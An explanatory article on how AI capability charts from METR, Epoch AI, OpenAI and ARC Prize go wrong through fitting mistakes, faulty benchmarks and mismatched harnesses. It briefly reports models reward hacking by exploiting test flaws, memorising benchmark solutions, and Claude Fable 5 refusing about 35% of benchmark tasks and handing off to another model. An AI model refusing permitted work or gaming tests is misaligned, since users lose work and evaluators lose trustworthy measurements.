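# Errors and Unfair Comparisons in AI Capability Charts, and How to Audit Them

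## What an AI capability chart shows and how it is made

An AI capability chart plots a measure of AI models' abilities against their release dates. Each point represents one model. A line through the points shows the pace of progress, and whoever draws the chart may extend that line past the newest model to estimate when AI will reach a higher level of ability. People with opposing views use these charts to argue about how soon AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work.

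To make a capability chart, researchers choose tasks, run models on them and score the attempts. They convert the scores into an index or a length of time, fit a line to the results for many models, and extend the line to a future date. Errors can enter at any step, and some shift the final date by a few weeks while others shift it by a year or more.

### The main charts

The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its vertical axis is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The paper that introduced the method, *Measuring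 AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the *doubling time* of the 50% horizon at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

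The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities. It combines scores from many *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark tends to reach *saturation* within months or a few years, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Combining easy old benchmarks with hard new ones lets the index compare models over a longer period. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, lists five groups of benchmarks in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, and it warns that only differences between models are meaningful. The two highest-scoring models are Fable 5.2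 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Comparison charts put companies or countries on a common scale and convert the vertical gap between them into months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, did this for companies. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's own scale. *Frontier models*, those among the most capable at their release, were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the gap equaled less than five months of progress.

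A chart can also follow one company. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed METR's finding that the company had progressed about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with other trend lines and other subsets of models. A one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the points quite well. METR could share almost none of the underlying data, so outsiders have little evidence for deciding which description is right.

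### Tasks, configurations and scores

METR's 1.1 suite holds 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR wants self-contained tasks that a program can score. This limits the conclusions the chart can support, because most paid work is less tidy and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

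METR also assigns each task a length. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, called the *human baseline*. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher usually estimates the time. Long tasks depend heavily on these estimates, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the 1.1 suite. METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The professionals also lack the background an employee would have, so their times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job.

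The next step is to choose a *configuration* and run the model. The configuration, which charts rarely show, consists of the model version, its *reasoning effort* (a setting that controls how much it computes before it answers), its budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), its tools, the number of attempts, and the *harness*. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. METR selects a harness on a small development set of tasks, then launches six independent runs on each test task, up to a token and time limit. A poor harness or a tight budget makes a model look weaker than it is, and two models may differ on the chart only because their configurations differ.

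METR measured part of this effect when it replaced Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same older tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria; o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR judged the effect of the software change small compared with that of changing the tasks. The ECI is more exposed to such differences. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but the scores it collects from outside generally come from different harnesses for different models, as Ho and colleagues explain. Developers may also report only their flattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the bias.

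METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and these marks can be wrong. A scoring program can contain mistakes, and a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking, and human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. When METR prepared the 1.1 suite, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, they were open to reward hacking, or their scoring contained errors.

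### From scores to a time horizon

A model now has a success rate on each task, and each task has a human length. METR fits a curve to these pairs, separately for each model. In the formula that METR gives, the chance of success is a logistic function of the gap between the log of the horizon and the log of the task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

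Here *t* is the human length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance is exactly 50%. Solving for the task length at which the chance is 80% gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take two invented models, both with a 50% horizon of two hours, one with *β* = 1 and one with *β* = 2.

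| Human length of task | Chance of success, *β* = 1 | Chance of success, *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The first model has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and the second has an 80% horizon of one hour. They appear at the same height on a chart of 50% horizons, although the second is more reliable on short tasks. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86.

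A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Errors at this step come from the code and from the shape of the fitted curve. A correction to METR's fitting code in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and METR found that reasonable alternative curves could lower them by up to 35%. The suite can also have too few hard tasks. Understanding AI points out that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot to estimate the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May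 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve for a different purpose. Ho and colleagues model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* a slope for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The fit estimates them together with the capabilities, in the manner of *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that infers how hard the questions are and how able the pupils are from the same answer sheets. The paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and the fit bridges the gaps through models and benchmarks that overlap.

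New results can therefore change the values of old models even when the data on those models have not changed, so two copies of the chart from different months may disagree slightly. A single number per model also cannot show specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

### Fitting the line and extending it

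METR draws its trend as an exponential, which is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. In March 2025 it found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It does not use a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown in the data. A separate dispute is whether equal distances on the axis represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

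The choice of models and starting date can matter more than the type of curve. With the 1.1 suite, and older estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time is 197 days if the line begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023, and 89 days if it begins in 2024. Anyone who extends the line has to pick one of these, and the chart may not show the others.

Extending the line assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it at the same rate, which no past data can test. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive and noted that it leaves out the causes of the trend.

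### Level errors and slope errors

A *level error* moves all points on a trend by the same factor, while a *slope error* changes how fast the trend rises. The two errors have very different effects on a forecast date.

Suppose that the horizon today is *H* and doubles every *D* days. It reaches a target *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) days. If the chart overstates every horizon by a factor *f*, the true starting point is *H*/*f*, and the wait grows by

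$$\text{shift in date} = D \times \log_2 f$$

The formula no longer contains the target, so a level error shifts the forecast date by the same number of days whether the forecast concerns next year or the next decade. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons that are twice too long make the forecast 131 days too early. If a correction cuts all horizons by 20%, the old values were 1.25 times too high, and the date moves about 42 days later. On the ECI, where the trend is a straight line in points, dividing the gap in points by the yearly gain gives the shift in years. dprkay calculated that at 29 points a year, a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points corresponds to three weeks.

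An error in the slope repeats at every doubling. METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, while its newer suite gave 131 days.

| Growth needed to reach the target | Wait at 131 days per doubling | Wait at 165 days per doubling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (2 doublings) | 262 days | 330 days | 68 days |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 655 days | 825 days | 170 days |
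| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 1,310 days | 1,650 days | 340 days |

After about four doublings, this difference produces a larger error than a twofold error in level would. A small conversion error can have the same effect. In the main text, Ho and colleagues equate their 0.55 units a year with a doubling time of around 5 months, but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4 months. Over three years, the two figures imply horizons that differ by a factor of about 3.5.

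A change to the data rarely moves every point equally. The new suite lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and this difference shortened the doubling time. The formula for the shift in date therefore holds only when the estimates for old and new models change by the same percentage.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human task times would affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about 157 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The reanalysis lacked the data to test one possible bias. If METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, the newest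 models' horizons would come out too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the one on the chart.

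## Errors that publishers found and corrected

In 2026 METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI each announced errors in capability measurements that they had published or recommended. METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting code, Epoch AI repaired a mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI stopped recommending two coding benchmarks. These announcements are good evidence that the errors existed, because each organisation had inspected the tasks or the code. Some give more information than others about how the error affected a chart.

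### METR's regularization mistake

METR's fit should choose, for each model, the horizon *h* and slope *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026 the code also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes. For a single model, the quantity that METR maximised was proportional to

$$C\sum_t w_t\big(S_t\log p_t+(1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big)-\beta^2,\qquad C=10$$

Here *S* is the model's success rate on task *t*, *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts, and *w* is a weight that keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. The sum is higher when the curve matches the data more closely. The last term subtracts more as the slope gets steeper, so the fitted curve is slightly flatter than the one that best matches the data.

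Statisticians call this kind of penalty *regularization* and often use it to stop a fit from following noise. Regularization makes sense when the value it pulls towards is plausible. METR's penalty pulled *β* towards zero, and a model with a slope of zero would succeed as often on ten-hour tasks as on one-minute tasks. METR later wrote that it had no good motivation for this choice. The penalty is still in the code, but *C* is now 100,000, which makes the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, too weak to matter in practice.

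Flattening the curve moved the 50% horizon in opposite directions for strong and weak models. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data determine the curve where success is high. A flatter curve through that region falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the data determine the curve where success is low. A flatter curve through that region reaches 50% at a shorter task length, which lowers the estimate.

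To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the data fix three hypothetical models' success rates on one-hour tasks, and the penalty lowers the slope from 1 to 0.9.

| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon, *β* = 1 | 50% horizon, *β* = 0.9 | 80% horizon, *β* = 1 | 80% horizon, *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (weak model) | 15 min | 13 min | 3.8 min | 2.8 min |
| 50% (middling model) | 1 h | 1 h | 15 min | 13 min |
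| 80% (strong model) | 4 h | 4 h 40 min | 1 h | 1 h |

METR's real results followed this pattern. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier language models less. It generally raised 80% horizons, with a larger effect on the earlier models.

The mistake raised the newest points most, so it was partly a level error and partly a slope error. The slope error was probably small. METR published its doubling time of 131 days in January 2026, before the correction. If the overstatement grew steadily from zero for models released three years earlier to 25% for the newest (the amount that a 20% cut removes), the corrected doubling time would be about 136 days. Claude Opus 4.6 still had the longest 50% horizon after the correction.

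METR's confidence intervals could not have revealed the problem. METR computes them by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time, and every fit contained the same penalty. The intervals were also much wider than the error. Two days after the correction, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Undoing a 20% cut would raise that to 15 hours at most, well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Even from the corrected figure, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative.

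The penalty appears to date from the original version of the model, which METR published in March 2025, so it probably stood for about a year. The changelog on METR's chart page has a one-line entry for 3 March that mentions a regularization mistake but not its direction or size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a "modelling error correction" and links to a thread on X. Later in March, METR published a longer post with the formula and the effect on each model. It also tested other modelling choices in that post, because one clear mistake made others more likely. METR did not say in the changelog or the longer post who had found the error. Its analysis code and data are public, so an outsider could have found it.

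### Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Most take a specialist several hours to solve, and some take days. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if that answer matches the stored answer and none otherwise. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point, and readers can't detect the error from a chart of total scores.

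Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning, dated 11 May 2026, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human review. It released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems and counts the changes by tier. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is at research level.

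| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The share rose between May and June. Either the human reviewers found errors that the AI review had missed, or they also fixed non-fatal ones. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI completed the original Tiers 1–3 in February 2025 and Tier 4 in June 2025. The errors in Tiers 1–3 therefore remained for more than 15 months, and those in Tier 4 for more than 11.

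Errors like these cap scores if a model can never earn a point on a faulty problem. With 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems faulty, a perfect model would have scored 62%. If the faults were spread at random, every model would have lost the same fraction of its true score. A chart would then have shown the models in the right order, but with scores that were too low and gaps that were too small. Progress would also have appeared to level off as the best models neared 62%, which a reader could have mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

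One model's Tier 4 score reportedly rose from 35% to 73% with the new version. These percentages match 17 of the original 48 private problems on which Epoch AI tests models, and 30 of the remaining 41. The corrections alone cannot fully explain the rise, because the model would reach only 29 of 41, or 71%, if it kept all 17 old successes and newly solved all 12 corrected problems. At least one more success probably came from running the model again, perhaps with different settings. If the faults had been random, removing the 62% ceiling they imposed would have raised a score of 35% to only about 56%. The faulty problems may therefore have been ones that this model was unusually likely to solve.

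A weaker model had less to gain or lose in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems. This variation makes it hard to attribute changes in ranking to the audit. Each problem in the new private set is worth 2.4 points, so two models one or two problems apart could swap places on a second run even if no problem had changed. Rankings change for a better reason when the faults are mainly in problems that one model can solve and another cannot. Researchers at Stanford (2025) warn that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones in this way.

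Epoch AI handled the disclosure well. It warned readers a month before it had a fix, kept the first version available, and published the number of corrections and removals in each part of the benchmark. A chart that joins scores from the two versions would still show a jump in June 2026 caused by the revision rather than by better models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions.

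### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix real software. The model receives a description of a problem from an open-source project, writes a change to the code, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. In August 2024, OpenAI released a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on this version became a standard part of announcements of new models.

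OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's endorsement of the benchmark after 18 months. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. The review found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.

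The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 legitimately, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that. The tests could therefore have caused a large part of the apparent slowdown.

OpenAI found a second fault that raised scores, which was that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original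 fix or the exact wording of the description. This fault can change rankings, because a model that has seen more of the solutions gains more.

OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which identified 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

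Models can still pass some of the tasks counted as "broken" in this audit. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56. Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Memorised solutions may explain some of the remaining passes. The corrected score could be higher or lower than 80.3%, so the audit gives no basis for redrawing the line.

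*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the retraction to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. In April, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.5 with a footnote about evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra's main complaint is that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were broken, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without them and see whether the ranking of models changes. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

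Epoch AI has begun to collect some of this information for other benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October 2026. Its directory labels each reviewed benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information. The last category is useful because readers tend to assume that a benchmark without known errors is sound. Epoch AI has a direct interest in the reviews' findings because its own capabilities index depends on scores from many benchmarks.

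### What a changelog can prove

In July 2026, outside researchers alleged drawing and labelling errors in a chart that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5. Anyone with the original image can check such a claim by measuring the height of each point or bar against the axis and comparing it with the printed value. Until someone does this, the allegation deserves less weight than the corrections by METR and Epoch AI. A drawing error can also mislead people who read values off the chart without affecting the underlying scores or any trend calculated from them.

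The number of errors that publishers have disclosed does not show how many remain in AI charts, because it also depends on what share of its errors each publisher finds and what share of those it announces. Suppose one organisation makes 20 errors and finds and announces ten, while another makes 100 and finds and announces five. The first will list twice as many corrections in its changelog, although 95 errors remain in the second organisation's charts and only ten in the first's.

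Changelogs also differ in what they record. METR's had 17 dated entries between March 2025 and May 2026. Only one was a correction, and nearly all the others added new models. The list omits the tasks that METR removed or revised for its 1.1 suite, because METR described them in a separate announcement. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of METR's errors, since it includes model additions and leaves out those task changes.

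The cluster of corrections in 2026 may reflect better tools for finding errors. Epoch AI used AI to review FrontierMath, and OpenAI says that current models make it practical to inspect tasks at a scale that was once too expensive. Older benchmarks that nobody has re-examined could be just as faulty.

Publishers also check some results more closely than others. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress slowed, and it examined only problems that o3 often failed. This was a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work, but it would miss most tests that accept incorrect work, because o3 would usually have passed those. A chart's known corrections may therefore be skewed towards errors that made models look weak, while errors that made them look strong stay in the data.

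An audit can estimate a benchmark's error rate if it covers every question or a random sample of them. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath comes closest to this, and its figure of 42% is a reasonable estimate for that benchmark. The figure does not apply to other benchmarks, because few people can check research-level mathematics and mistakes in it are unusually easy to miss. For a chart with no such audit, an empty changelog is weak evidence of accuracy. A long changelog that gives the date, size and direction of each correction at least shows that someone has been checking, and readers can use it to identify which older copies of the chart to distrust.

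## Comparisons across different compute, tools and settings

A chart with no errors can still mislead if its models were run in different configurations. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* says a score depends on the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method, and predicts that small changes to these would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks. When a chart shows only model names, readers attribute the effects of the other three factors to the model.

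To measure how much a setting matters, testers have to keep the model fixed and change that setting alone. Few published comparisons do this. The best of them show that the effect of one setting depends heavily on the others.

### Reasoning effort and limits

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean the model finished 60% of the games.

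ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
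|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points under the Standard harness and less than one point under the adapter. But under the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. The runs at max effort were also the cheapest. A model that plans better probably needs fewer moves, and each move is another paid request.

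A token limit can make a model score lower with reasoning on than with it off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. With its "thinking" mode on, the model scored 7.9%, and on 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. With thinking off and the same limit, it scored 44–52%.

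This difference undermined a claim of progress. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the small model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and raised its score with thinking on from 7.9% to 48.1%. A chart of those two figures would show a sixfold gain, but the unedited model could reach about the same score as the edited one with one setting changed. Astra's edits to a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

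Spending limits also affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. That is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version tested. A chart that placed 87.5% at o3's release date would therefore show the wrong model, with a compute budget that doesn't match most users'.

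### Attempts and votes

Testers can also give a model several attempts at each task and combine the results in different ways. Under *best-of-many* scoring, the model passes if any attempt succeeds. Under *majority voting*, it submits the answer that it produced most often. A stricter test requires every attempt to succeed. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, then

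$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

With five attempts, the same model can look weak or nearly perfect.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

Best-of-many scoring is informative when correct answers are easy to recognise, as when a computer can check a formal proof. Otherwise a user has five answers and does not know which to trust. Majority voting does not require anyone to check the answers, but it helps only when the correct answer is the most common one, and it does harm when a wrong answer is more common. The table assumes that all wrong attempts give the same answer. If they give different answers, the correct answer can win the vote with much less than half of the attempts.

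A model's average score on a benchmark is not enough to predict how much extra attempts will help. A model that always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third and has an even chance on the rest would score 50% with one attempt. With five attempts and best-of-many scoring, it would score 66%, far below the 97% that the table gives for a single task with an even chance. METR saw roughly this mix of success rates for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours.

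The best-known dispute over the number of attempts dates from February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. xAI's chart of results on a mathematics competition included Grok 3 scores based on the most common of 64 answers to each question. The chart left out the corresponding score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model that outscored Grok 3 when each had a single attempt.

Human scores can also combine several people's results. The human score of 100% on the second ARC-AGI benchmark means that at least two of the two to ten people who attempted each task solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On the first benchmark, two people scored 97% and 98% separately and 100% together. A chart that draws a human line at 100% above a model's single-attempt score compares a group's combined result with the result of one attempt.

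### Tools, internet access and harness

A harness can supply tools that change the kind of problem a model has to solve. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, the model wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

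A harness can raise scores far more on some tasks than on others. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but scored 0.0% on another game both with and without it. A harness adapted to certain tasks may add little on unfamiliar ones.

When a model has internet access, a question meant to test its knowledge becomes a test of search, and the model may find the answer already published. The original fixes for SWE-bench's tasks, for example, are online, so scores with and without internet access do not belong on the same line of a chart.

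Sometimes the harness or service brings in a second model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log, not in the response. The evaluators handled this well by comparing Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it had handled alone and on those where Opus 4.8 had contributed. The combined score measures what the service can do for a customer, while the other isolates Fable 5 on a smaller and possibly easier set of tasks.

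Results can change even when testers intend to change only the software. When METR moved to Inspect, its estimate for o3 fell by the equivalent of about 35 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

### Which model leads on ARC-AGI-3

The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported, after the foundation released its annual results on 4 December, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter for OpenAI's models and 70.3% under the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%. Mowshowitz had reported 79% for it in November, which would also put it ahead.

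ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which is almost certainly an adapter score, because the score it lists for Gemini 4 Argon is the adapter score. If so, the four models compare as follows.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probable) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
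| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the Standard harness and trails it by about two points under the adapter. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% under the adapter with Fable 5.2's 81.2% under the Standard harness would give GPT-6.2 Astra a 19-point lead that it doesn't have under either harness.

The adapter scores are weak evidence of which model is stronger, because all four are close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points across its effort levels, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. The Standard scores separate the models better, but a reader needs to know each model's effort level to judge the 11-point gap, because GPT-6 Astra's Standard score varied by 45 points with effort.

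GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. Across games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. If the hidden test set still contained 55 games, as it did earlier in 2026, the two runs cost about $340 and $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

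OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the setup makes such a difference. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one that summarises a long conversation instead of dropping the oldest messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as many output tokens.

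OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra. The experiment's one weakness is that OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings people use in practice. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage, even if every model gets the same harness. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that does not favour any company, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Both positions are reasonable. The Standard harness measures, among other things, how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a real ability, but many users never need it.

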